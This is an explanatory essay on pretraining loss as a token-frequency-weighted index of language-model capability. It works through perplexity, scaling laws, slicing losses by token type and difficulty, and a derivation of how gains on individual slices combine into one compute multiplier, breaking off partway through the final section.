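# Pretraining loss as a capability index weighted by token frequency

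## What a loss figure measures and how it became a measure of progress

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, a phase called pretraining, and use a single number, the loss, to track how well it predicts. Researchers now also use loss to measure how fast the methods for building language models are improving, by comparing how much computation an old method and a new one need to reach the same loss. Forecasts of AI progress and some proposals for regulating AI draw on the results.

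The loss is an average over every position in a text, so common kinds of writing count for more than rare ones. Ordinary prose is much more common than steps of difficult reasoning, so an estimate of progress based on loss may mostly reflect changes on ordinary prose. The size of this bias is unknown, and its direction depends on whether new methods help common text or rare text more.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

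Models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A token is one unit at one position in a text, while a token type is an entry in the vocabulary and may occur many times. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reports 884,647 tokens but only 29,066 types in Shakespeare's works. A token's context is the text before it, which the model uses to predict the token.

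To score a model, researchers take a test text kept out of the training corpus and look up the probability the model gave to each token in it. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61. The model's loss on the whole text, or cross-entropy loss, is the mean of its token losses, and lower is better.

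Take the sentence "nine plus nine is eighteen", and let each word be one token. It has five tokens and four types, since "nine" occurs twice. Suppose that a model gives the following probabilities, invented here for the sake of the arithmetic:

| Token | Context | Probability | Loss on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine | (none) | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| plus | nine | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| nine | nine plus | 0.10 | 2.30 |
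| is | nine plus nine | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| eighteen | nine plus nine is | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The last column adds up to 10.13, and dividing by five gives a loss of 2.03. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, here about 7.6. The model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.6 equally likely words at each step, and Jurafsky and Martin describe perplexity as a weighted average branching factor. Loss and perplexity carry the same information, and papers report either.

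Because of the logarithm, the change in loss depends only on the ratio between the old probability and the new one. Suppose an improved model raises the probability of "eighteen" from 0.25 to 0.95, so that it now gets the sum right almost every time. Its loss on the sentence falls from 2.03 to 1.76. Another model leaves "eighteen" at 0.25 but raises the opening "nine" from 0.01 to 0.038, because it predicts sentence openings slightly better. Its loss also falls to 1.76, although it is no better at addition.

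Jurafsky and Martin warn that a model will score artificially well if the test text has slipped into its training data, and that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies. A model that splits words into more pieces makes more, and easier, predictions over the same page.

### The average as an index

The loss is an index in the statistical sense, a weighted sum of components. When tokens are grouped by type, the loss is the sum of each type's average loss multiplied by its share of the tokens. In the sentence above, "nine" has a weight of two fifths and every other type has one fifth. These weights come from how often the words happen to occur, not from anyone's choice. A consumer price index has the same form, in which statisticians average the price changes of bread, rent and fuel and weight each by its share of household spending. Those weights reflect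 what matters to a household budget, whereas a word's share of a test text reflects only how often people wrote it.

Over a longer text the weights become very uneven. Jurafsky and Martin computed word frequencies from their own book and found that "the" makes up about 6% of the words, "however" about 0.03%, and "polyphonic" about two in a million. In a test text with those frequencies, "the" would have about 33,000 times the weight of "polyphonic".

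Their toy example shows the effect. The language has three words, red, green and blue, and the test text is "red red red red blue". Model A gives each word a probability of one third and has a perplexity of 3. Model B gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, and has a perplexity of 1.89, so B is the better model by this measure. The corresponding losses are 1.10 for A and 0.64 for B. On the blue token, however, B's loss is 2.30 against A's 1.10, and the average hides this because four of the five tokens are red. If the test text had contained as many blues as reds, B's loss would have been 1.26, higher than A's.

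There is nothing wrong with B if its users mostly want red. Jurafsky and Martin advise choosing a test text that reflects the language the model will be used for, such as chemistry lectures for a system that transcribes them, or a wide variety of texts for a general-purpose model. This advice is fairly specific for the transcription system, but it doesn't specify how much of each kind of text to include for a general-purpose model. In practice, the proportions come from whatever the chosen corpus contains.

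### From loss to compute

Loss became a measure of progress through scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and varied their size, data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training). Loss fell smoothly as each increased, following a power law. When compute was well allocated, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%.

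Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted over 400 models with a formula that later work has often taken as its starting point:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because even an ideal predictor cannot predict with certainty which word a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from a finite amount of training. Together they make up the reducible loss, the part that more compute or better algorithms could remove.

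The general form of this law has held up better than its fitted constants. When Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit, they found that the published constants did not match data read off the original plots. They traced the mismatch to an optimiser that had stopped too early and to careless rounding, and their own fit agreed with the other two methods in the original paper. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that there is no settled explanation of why the loss should follow a power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, accordingly treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between regimes. The floor E is especially uncertain. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that their models were approaching it, so its value comes from extrapolation, and any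 error in it carries over into the division of the loss into reducible and irreducible parts.

A curve that links loss to compute lets researchers express a better algorithm as an amount of compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, uses "algorithmic progress" for innovations in areas such as network design and training procedure that reduce the compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers measure this progress with the compute multiplier, also called the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old algorithm needs to match the new one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives an example in which a model needs three times as much compute with algorithm A as with algorithm A′ to reach the same pretraining loss, so A′ has a multiplier of 3 relative to A. Effective compute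 is training compute times the multiplier. A run of 10^24 operations with A′ has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24, because A would have needed that much for the same result.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Ho and colleagues also calculated the compute multiplier for one particular change. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that developers were building models too large and training them on too few tokens, and had proposed a better recipe. Ho and colleagues fixed a compute budget and calculated the lowest loss that Kaplan and colleagues' older recipe could reach with it. They then calculated how much compute the newer recipe needed to reach the same loss, and divided the first budget by the second to get the multiplier. It was about 1.75 at the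 scale of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and about 4 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger model that Google built later. The multiplier for a single change therefore depends on scale, so a figure reported without its scale is incomplete.

The conversion also magnifies small differences in loss, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, a multiplier of 3 corresponds to a loss only about 5% lower at equal compute, say 2.37 instead of 2.50. Anything else that changes the average loss by a few per cent, such as a different mix of test text, can therefore change the multiplier a lot.

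### Why researchers use loss anyway

Forethought observes that hardly anyone wants a low loss for its own sake. People want models that write working code or solve problems, and the direct way to measure that is to give each model the task and count its successes. Jurafsky and Martin call this the best kind of evaluation but add that it is often very expensive. Measuring loss takes only a text and one pass of the model over it, with no application or graders. Nearly every token also provides a little information, because the probability of the right word can rise long before the model ranks that word first, whereas a test that marks answers right or wrong shows no change until the answer changes from wrong to right.

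Loss also varies fairly little between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. Kaplan and colleagues put this variation at roughly 0.02, which is less than 1% of a loss of 2.5. Because their curve of loss against compute is so flat, however, a difference of 0.02 in loss is equivalent to a difference of about 17% in compute. That hardly matters to a claimed compute multiplier of 3, but it is nearly as large as the gain from a claimed multiplier of 1.2.

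Perplexity's deciding advantage for studying long-run trends is probably its historical record. An essay in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter notes that benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI systems, saturate too quickly to capture such trends, because scores go from near zero to near the maximum within a few years. Models are not close to a similar limit on perplexity, and researchers have reported it for a long time. Ho and colleagues gathered perplexities for some 400 models from over 200 papers. They chose perplexity for two main reasons: the data was abundant, and perplexity converts directly into loss, so it can be used in the scaling laws.

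None of these reasons concerns the weights. Jurafsky and Martin say that a fall in perplexity usually goes with better performance on tasks but does not guarantee it, and that it should be confirmed on a real task where possible. A multiplier based on loss alone has not been confirmed in this way.

Some early evidence suggests that the choice of evaluation text may not matter much. Kaplan and colleagues trained models only on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then also measured their loss on books, Wikipedia and a general web scrape. As the models grew, the loss on each of these fell almost in parallel with the loss on WebText2. If better algorithms lowered loss in the same way as larger models, one broad text would serve about as well as another. But the experiment varied model size and held the algorithm fixed, and every text was a broad mixture in which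 rare material has little weight. When Kaplan and colleagues compared two designs, the gain was uneven. The LSTM, an older kind of network, predicted tokens near the start of a context as well as the Transformer but fell behind on later ones, so the Transformer's advantage depended on which tokens were counted.

These details matter when the figures are used outside the research literature. Forethought cites a proposed international agreement that would cap the size of training runs. Its drafters estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The cap has to allow for progress in the capabilities that worry them, which are unlikely to include predicting common words such as "the". So when someone reports that an algorithm is three times more efficient, it is fair to ask which text they measured it on.

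## Finding which tokens and contexts make up the average loss

Knowing which test text a researcher used isn't enough to tell what makes up the average loss, because any large text mixes many kinds of token in unrecorded proportions. Evaluation code computes a loss for every token before averaging, so to recover those proportions a researcher only has to keep the individual losses and sort them into groups.

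### Recording and grouping the losses

The procedure has three steps. Run the model over the test text and save each token with its context and its loss. Assign every token to exactly one slice, which is a subset of tokens with the same type, subject, kind of context or level of difficulty. Then report each slice's token share (the fraction of all tokens that fall in it), its mean loss and its share of the total loss. The average loss L is the same weighted sum as before, with slices in place of token types:

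L = Σ w_s × L_s

Slice s contributes a share w_s × L_s / L of the total loss, where w_s is the slice's share of tokens, L_s is its mean loss, and L is the mean loss over all tokens. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, writes out this decomposition for a whole vocabulary, with one slice per token type. Any other division also works if every token falls in exactly one slice.

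The formula for L needs each slice's mean loss per token, and a different kind of average can reverse a result. Cooper and Scholak (2024), in *Perplexed*, recorded the token losses of SantaCoder, a 1.1-billion-parameter code model, on a sample of Python files from GitHub. They concluded that calls to functions defined in the same project were harder to predict than calls to outside code, with a loss of 0.777 against 0.636. Those averages count twelve kinds of syntax element equally. Weighting the kinds by their token counts gives about 0.72 for internal calls and 0.77 for external ones. Internal calls are harder in ten of the twelve kinds, but external calls contain proportionally more strings and opening brackets, which are hard to predict in both types of call.

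Measuring the loss on a small slice accurately also requires a long text. In the same data, the losses on tokens of one kind mostly have a standard deviation of 1 to 2, so an average over 100 tokens has a standard error of 0.1 to 0.2. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues built Paloma, a collection of test texts from 546 subject areas, websites, forums and programming languages, and aimed for at least 100,000 tokens from each (*A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, 2023). A slice that covers 0.1% of a 100,000-token sample would contain only 100 tokens.

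Token share measures how often a slice occurs, and loss share measures how much of the current loss comes from it. How much a slice can still lower the average depends on its share of the reducible loss, the part that better prediction could remove. *MiLe Loss* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of loss that may be irreducible. After "I like playing", a model might give "basketball" a probability of 0.18, because "football" and "golf" would also fit. The loss on "basketball" is then 1.71, and an ideal predictor might do no better.

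A single model's losses don't show how much of the loss is reducible. A rough way to estimate this is to run a much stronger model over the same tokens and compare the losses on each slice. If the average loss falls from L to L′ overall, and from L_s to L′_s on a slice containing a fraction w_s of the tokens, then the slice accounts for w_s × (L_s − L′_s) / (L − L′) of the improvement. This share is negative if the stronger model does worse on the slice. The method counts only the loss that the stronger model removes, and a still better model might remove more.

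### How much the commonest token types contribute

Most published measurements break the loss down by token type, which doesn't require judging what a passage is doing. Magnusson and colleagues ran Pythia-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, over text from the largest websites in C4, a filtered scrape of the web. About 5% of the types accounted for roughly half of the total loss. Frequent types had a lower mean loss than rare ones, so their large share comes from how often they occur. The pattern was similar for other models and texts. The ranking of types is approximate because it uses each type's position in the vocabulary as a proxy for its frequency, and the two had a correlation of only about −0.52.

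Su and colleagues drew the line by how much text the types cover. They sorted the token types of the Pile, a large English corpus for training language models, from commonest to rarest and made three buckets, which cover 80%, 15% and 5% of the tokens. They then measured the perplexity of a LLaMA model with 6.7 billion parameters on each bucket in the Pile's validation set. The logarithm of a perplexity is a loss, so the formula above turns their three figures into loss shares, if the validation set has the same 80/15/5 split:

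| Types | Token share | Perplexity | Mean loss | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 80% | 4.32 | 1.46 | 69% |
| Medium | 15% | 13.54 | 2.61 | 23% |
| Rare | 5% | 15.52 | 2.74 | 8% |

The running text of *MiLe Loss* gives slightly higher perplexities than its table, but both give the same shares of the loss. Common types make up a smaller share of the loss than of the text because the model predicts them better. Rare types have higher losses, so they make up a larger share of the loss than of the text, but that share is still only a twelfth. Halving the loss on every rare type while leaving the others unchanged would lower the average by about 4%.

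In a more recent measurement, token share and loss share differ even less. Kim trained models with 85 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a curated collection of web text, and measured their loss by word. The 2,500 most common words cover 74.4% of that corpus and account for nearly 75% of the loss. With more training data, or with a model of 450 million parameters, their share of the loss stayed between about 74% and 78%. These models are very small by 2026 standards and may still have much to learn about common words, so the proportions could differ at larger scale. Kim also found that enlarging the vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 entries lowered the overall loss from 3.18 to 3.14 but raised the average loss on the 20,000 rarest words from 11.2 to 13.4.

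A bigger model can also have a lower average loss while predicting some tokens worse. Magnusson and colleagues found that Pythia-7B had lower perplexity than the one-billion-parameter Pythia model in every domain. But the smaller model was better at predicting some token types, from 8.5% of types on the C4 websites to 32.1% on a collection of tweets. Most of these types were rare, so the differences could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the frequent types, and the smaller model was better on around 10% of those. In one corpus, it was better at predicting "I", which occurred 14,703 times.

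Cooper and Scholak found a rank correlation of about −0.32 between a token type's frequency and its loss in SantaCoder's results, which they called relatively strong. The square of that is about 0.10, so types' frequency ranks explain about a tenth of the variation in their loss ranks. For kinds of syntax element, the correlation was −0.03, which is close to zero. The highest and lowest losses are also noisy, because nine of the ten worst-predicted tokens occurred only once in the test files, as did the best-predicted token, the word fragment "usiness".

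### Why rare token types are a poor stand-in for reasoning

Common token types can appear in rare contexts that require difficult reasoning, so the rare bucket's 8% of the loss doesn't measure the weight of reasoning. In the sentence "Since n squared is even, n must be even", every word is common, so a slice of rare types would leave out almost the whole sentence. Yet predicting the last word depends on a fact about whole numbers, and a model without that fact has little reason to prefer "even" to "odd". In most of the text where "even" occurs, as in "even though", the prediction needs no mathematics.

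Arithmetic shows the division more exactly. Suppose that a test text contains the question "What is 37 × 24?" followed by this line of working:

37 × 24 = 740 + 148 = 888

If each number and each sign is one token, the line has nine tokens. The model can copy 37 and 24 from the question. The four signs are formulaic, since worked answers usually look like this. Only 740, 148 and 888 need the calculation. The table gives two models some invented probabilities:

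| Role in the line | Tokens | Weaker model: probability (loss) | Stronger model: probability (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 37, 24 | 0.95 (0.05) | 0.95 (0.05) |
| Formulaic | ×, =, +, = | 0.90 (0.11) | 0.90 (0.11) |
| Calculated | 740, 148, 888 | 0.10 (2.30) | 0.80 (0.22) |

The three calculated tokens make up a third of the line but account for 93% of the weaker model's loss on it and all of the stronger model's advantage. Dividing tokens by type would not isolate them, because 740 also occurs in prices, page numbers and addresses, and a tokenizer that splits numbers into digits would turn 888 into three copies of "8", a very common type.

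Now put this line in a text with 991 tokens of ordinary prose, on which the weaker model has a mean loss of 2.5. Suppose that an ideal predictor could bring the prose down to 2.2 and the calculated tokens to zero, and could do nothing about the copied and formulaic ones. The three shares then come apart:

| Slice | Tokens | Token share | Share of total loss | Share of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
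| Prose | 991 | 99.1% | 99.7% | 97.7% |
| Copied and formulaic | 6 | 0.6% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Calculated | 3 | 0.3% | 0.28% | 2.3% |

The calculation's share of the reducible loss is about eight times its share of the total loss, because most of the loss on prose comes from choices that no predictor could foresee. That share is still only about a fortieth. The gap between the two shares depends on the assumed floor for the prose loss, which is as uncertain as the constant E. If the loss on prose could fall to 2.0, the calculation's share of the reducible loss would drop to 1.4%.

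Rare tokens can also be easy to predict. A rare surname is hard to predict when it first appears in an article but easy afterwards, when the model can copy it, and a rare fragment such as "usiness" is easy after "B". In Cooper and Scholak's data, an opening bracket had a mean loss of 0.91 in calls to outside code and 1.22 in calls to the project's own functions, but the standard deviation within each group was about 2. The token type was the same throughout, so the variation came from the contexts.

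### Slicing by difficulty and by skill

The simplest way to take context into account is to sort tokens by their own loss. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded the losses of Pythia models of several sizes on about 10 million tokens from the Pile. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but they add almost nothing to the mean. Most of the mean came from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits (about 3.5 to 6.9 nats), which means the model gave the right token a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000.

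Common token types account for most of the loss, and so do hard tokens. Both can be true because a common word can appear where the model assigned it a low probability. But a hard token doesn't necessarily involve reasoning. For example, the name of a new character in a novel has a high loss, most of which is irreducible.

Sorting tokens by an old model's loss also biases its comparison with a new one. Some of the tokens with the highest losses are there because the old model happened to do unusually badly on them. A second model of the same quality would do better on those tokens and worse on others, so the "hard" slice would show progress where there was none. It is safer to define difficulty with a third model, or from properties of the text, before looking at either model's results.

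Michaud and colleagues also proposed a theory in which the components of the loss are skills. They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. To continue "2534 + 7261 =", for example, a model has to be able to add, because memorising every such sum would be hopelessly inefficient. Models learn quanta in order of how often they help, and the frequencies follow a power law, so the k-th quantum helps on a randomly drawn token with a probability p_k proportional to k^−(α+1). If learning a quantum lowers the loss from b to a on the tokens that need it, a model that has learned the first n quanta has an average loss of approximately

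L_n = a + c × n^−α

where c is a constant that depends on a, b and α. Each skill arrives abruptly, but the average over thousands of skills falls smoothly, with the power-law shape of the scaling laws.

In this theory, a skill's weight in the index is p_k, the fraction of tokens it helps predict. Suppose that one token in 100,000 needs a certain skill, and that learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.5. The average loss then falls by 0.000045. Kaplan and colleagues measured a random variation of about 0.02 between training runs, which is more than 400 times as large, so nobody would notice from the average if a model gained or lost the skill. Michaud and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same relation, that one might forecast when a capability will appear by estimating how often it would help predict the training text.

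They also looked for quanta in a real model. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters, predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped together those whose losses depended on the model's parameters in a similar way. Most groups involved a single token type, usually with a coherent reason for predicting it. One group instead contained cases of continuing a numbered sequence, where the tokens to predict were many different numbers. A study of reasoning needs groups of this kind. But the method needed a lot of computation, and they applied it only to this small model. The group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, against the −1.08 that the theory predicts from the scaling curve, and they put the uncertainty of their measurement at 0.2 or more.

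The theory has weaknesses that matter when using it to assign weights. On most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes rather than one, which suggests that many skills contribute to one prediction. In that case, a token does not belong to one skill, and the shares of different skills no longer simply add up. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also treat skills as independent, although it may be more realistic to assume that some depend on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still builds on the theory, using it to derive a scaling law for models trained on the same corpus several times, on the reasoning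 that repetition does not create new rare skills.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of the idea on real training runs. It tracks the loss on individual tokens of a fixed validation set across over 110 runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters trained on a mixture of Chinese and English text, books, papers, mathematics and code. A token's loss typically stayed high, dropped within a short interval and then levelled off. Wang, Yang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss to estimate when the drop happened and how large it was. The same token dropped at about the same time in runs with different random seeds, so the timing seems to depend on the token and its context, not on chance. The timing also broadly matched what one would expect from the token's frequency and from how far back in the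 text the information needed to predict it lies.

The share of reducible loss therefore changes as models improve, because a token contributes to the fall of the average only around the time of its drop. If most steps of difficult mathematics drop late, they will have almost no weight in a comparison between two small models and may have more at a larger scale. Wang, Yang and colleagues also found tokens that stayed unlearned throughout, but their data aren't enough to tell which of these are unpredictable and which a bigger model would learn. Their curves allow one main drop per token, whereas Michaud and colleagues saw several on most tokens. The two accounts differ less than they first appear, because Wang, Yang and colleagues offer the S-shape as a simple way to extract the main drop from noisy data.

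### Uncertain tokens in chains of reasoning

Another line of work starts from text in which a model reasons its way to an answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They collected more than a million tokens of its reasoning and calculated the entropy at each position. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

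H = −Σ p_j × log p_j

The sum runs over every entry j in the vocabulary, and p_j is the probability of that entry. When a model samples each token from its own probabilities, as this one did, the entropy equals the expected loss on the next token, so sorting by entropy also sorts by expected loss.

About half of the tokens (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the model was practically certain, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. Many of the most uncertain tokens were connecting words such as "however", "since" and "thus", or words that begin a step in a derivation, such as "suppose" and "assume". The most certain were often word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang, Yu and colleagues describe the uncertain tokens as forks, where the reasoning could go in several directions.

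They then tested whether the forks matter, using reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for a correct final answer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, updating on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked about as well as updating on all tokens. For a 32-billion-parameter model it worked better, by 11 points on the 2025 competition and almost 8 on the 2024 one. Training on only the other 80% made performance much worse. The results cover one family of models and are strongest for competition mathematics, but they are good evidence that a minority of positions steers the reasoning, and that common words often fill those positions.

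They are weaker evidence about pretraining loss. At a fork, "since" and "suppose" may both lead to a correct proof, so much of the loss there is irreducible, like the loss on "basketball". A model's own text also differs from human test text, where the next token may be one that the model considered very unlikely. The ranking also depends on which model's entropy is used. A strong model is nearly certain of 888 once it has written 740 + 148, so the sum would fall in its low-entropy half, together with the word endings. For a weaker model, the same token may be among the hardest in the text. A reasoning slice chosen by the strong model's entropy would therefore include "however" but leave out the sum, even though the two models differ most on the sum.

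## How slice gains combine into one compute multiplier

A slice multiplier is the compute multiplier measured on one slice of a test text, and it can vary widely between slices. An algorithm might be worth 1.5 times the compute on prose and 30 times on reasoning, but a published estimate usually gives one number for the whole text. That number is a kind of average of the slice multipliers, but the slices are not weighted by their share of the tokens, and the ordinary way of averaging gives the wrong answer.

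### Loss as a function of compute

For the N parameters and D training tokens in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. If a developer always chooses the split with the lowest loss, the two reducible terms shrink at the same rate as the budget C grows. The formula then reduces to

L(C) = E + A × C^−b, where b = αβ / (α + β)

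and A is a new constant. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, use a law of this form to calculate compute multipliers.

The exponent b is small but uncertain. Kaplan and colleagues' value of about 0.05 comes from a curve without a floor, which treats the whole loss as reducible. Subtracting a floor makes the exponent larger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, subtracted 1.9 from their losses before fitting a power law. With that floor, a loss of 2.5 contains only 0.6 of reducible loss, so b would have to be about 0.2 for the total to fall as fast as it does on Kaplan and colleagues' curve. But an exponent near 0.05 is also possible with a floor. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) fits a separate law for each evaluation domain,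 after converting benchmark results to a loss-like scale, and gives typical values of 0.06 for α and 0.20 for β, which put b just under 0.05. The examples below use 0.1, and also 0.05 where the difference matters.

### The derivation

The following derivation does not come from a published paper. It needs only the definition of the multiplier and these assumptions:

- Both algorithms train on the same data, and the test text and vocabulary are the same for both.
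- On slice k, the old algorithm's loss at compute C is e_k + a_k × C^−b. The floor e_k and the scale a_k can differ between slices, but all slices share the exponent b.
- On slice k, the new algorithm does as well as the old one would with m_k times as much compute. It leaves the floor where it was.

Let s_k be the token share of slice k, which the previous section's formula called w_s. The old algorithm's average loss is

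L_old(C) = Σ s_k e_k + C^−b × Σ s_k a_k

The first sum is the floor of the whole text. For the new algorithm, m_k × C takes the place of C in each slice:

L_new(C) = Σ s_k e_k + C^−b × Σ s_k a_k m_k^−b

The overall multiplier M is the factor by which the old algorithm's compute has to rise for the two losses to be equal, so L_old(M × C) = L_new(C). The floors cancel, and so does C^−b:

M^−b × Σ s_k a_k = Σ s_k a_k m_k^−b

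Dividing by the sum on the left gives the result:

M^−b = Σ w_k m_k^−b, where w_k = s_k a_k / Σ s_j a_j

Slice k contributes s_k a_k C^−b to the reducible loss of the whole text, so w_k is its share of that loss. This share can be very different from its share of the tokens. In the earlier example of a worked multiplication in a page of prose, the calculated tokens made up 0.3% of the text but contributed 2.3% of its reducible loss.

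The formula is a weighted power mean, so M lies between the smallest and the largest slice multiplier. If the multipliers are all equal, M equals them whatever the weights are, so the choice of test text matters only when an algorithm helps some slices more than others. Because b is small, M is close to the weighted geometric mean, which is the product of the slice multipliers, each raised to the power of its weight. For example, a multiplier of 30 on a slice with a weight of 2% contributes a factor of 30^0.02, or about 1.07.

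### How far the assumptions hold

Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the loss on a single token drops abruptly, so the power law describes very small slices poorly. The loss on a few hundred tokens that all depend on one skill would probably drop in a step, and a multiplier fitted to them would depend heavily on whether the two models were on the same side of that step.

Larger slices may follow power laws with different exponents. Brandfonbrener, Anand and Vyas (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, compared losses across datasets, some entirely code and others with no code. They found that the losses are related by shifted power laws, meaning that once a constant is subtracted from each loss, one is proportional to a power of the other. Two datasets share an exponent only if that power is 1.

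The floor depends on both the training corpus and the test text. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) defines it as the loss that a model of unlimited size would reach on a particular test text with unlimited data from a particular training corpus. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) also lets the other constants of the law depend on the training mixture. The derivation therefore requires both algorithms to train on the same data. A new algorithm might also reach a loss on some slice that is below the old algorithm's floor. No amount of compute would then let the old algorithm match it, so the slice would have no finite multiplier.

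### An example with prose, code and reasoning

Suppose that a test text is 90% prose, 8% code and 2% reasoning. Let b be 0.1 and let a_k be the same for every slice, so that the weights equal the token shares. A new algorithm has a multiplier of 1.5 on prose, 3 on code and 30 on reasoning. Raising these to the power −0.1 gives 0.960, 0.896 and 0.712, the fractions of each slice's reducible loss that remain. Their weighted sum is

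0.90 × 0.960 + 0.08 × 0.896 + 0.02 × 0.712 = 0.950

The new algorithm leaves 95% of the reducible loss, and M is 0.950^−10, or about 1.67. The ordinary weighted average of the three multipliers would be 2.19. The table shows what happens to M when the weights or the slice multipliers change:

| Weights (prose, code, reasoning) | Slice multipliers | M |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 1.5, 3, 30 | 1.67 |
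| 50%, 25%, 25% | 1.5, 3, 30 | 3.51 |
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 2, 2, 1 | 1.97 |
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 1.77, 1, 1 | 1.67 |

The first two rows use the same algorithm on different test text, yet the estimate more than doubles from the first to the second. The algorithm in the third row does nothing for reasoning but gets a higher M than the one with a thirtyfold gain, so a lab that chose between them by average loss would pick the wrong one for mathematics. Even if the third algorithm's multiplier on reasoning were 0.5, meaning that it needed twice as much compute to do equally well there, M would only drop to 1.94. The first and last rows have the same M, so the published figure can't distinguish an algorithm that improved mostly on reasoning from one that improved only on prose.

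Equal values of a_k are a simplifying assumption. If reasoning had five times the a_k of the other slices, its weight would be 9% and the first row's M would rise to 2.0. With a fifth of their a_k, M would be 1.6. It isn't clear which is closer to the truth. The multiplication example suggests a high a_k for reasoning. But *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a blog essay based on experience of training models, points out that good models often have lower perplexity on maths and code than on random web text. A textbook is fairly predictable to a reader who understands the subject, while a blogger may go off on tangents and mention friends whose names appear nowhere else. A slice's reducible loss can't exceed its total loss, so a low loss on maths limits the weight of maths. The essay warns that much of its content is "vibes", and researchers who need the weights would have to measure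 them for their own model and text.

### The ceiling on a small slice

As a slice multiplier grows without limit, m_k^−b goes to zero and the slice's reducible loss disappears. If nothing else changes, the overall multiplier is then

M_max = (1 − w_k)^(−1/b)

For the 2% slice and b = 0.1, this is 0.98^−10, or about 1.22. A model that learned to predict reasoning as well as any predictor could, and was otherwise unchanged, would register as a 22% gain in compute efficiency. With b = 0.05 the ceiling is 0.98^−20, or about 1.50. The table gives the ceiling for larger slices and for the steeper exponent that a high floor implies:

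| Share of reducible loss | b = 0.05 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.50 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 8.2 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 315 | 18 | 4.2 |

The ceiling is a serious restriction for a small slice but quickly stops being one as the slice grows. It also depends strongly on b, because the formula has to convert a change in loss into compute. The earlier example hardly depends on b, because its slice multipliers were already in units of compute. Setting b = 0.05 only changes M from 1.67 to 1.68. So an error in the exponent b matters little when combining measured slice multipliers, but a lot when only a difference in loss is available.

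At a loss of 2.5 with a floor of 1.9, the 2% slice contributes 0.012 to the reducible loss, which is less than the random variation of about 0.02 between training runs. A researcher who compares the average loss from one run of each algorithm could therefore miss that a model had completely mastered reasoning, or conclude that it had when it hadn't.

The ceiling assumes that nothing else changes, which is an extreme condition. A model that became much better at mathematics would probably also predict some ordinary prose better, such as a newspaper's explanation of a tax change or the end of a detective story. The prose slice would then improve too, and M could exceed the ceiling. The size of the excess would depend on how general the new skill is, which a slice defined by subject doesn't measure.

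### How the weights move with scale

With a common exponent, the weights are the same at every level of compute, because every slice's reducible loss shrinks by the same factor. They start to move once each slice has its own exponent b_k. Slice k's share of the reducible loss is then

r_k(C) = s_k a_k C^−b_k / Σ s_j a_j C^−b_j

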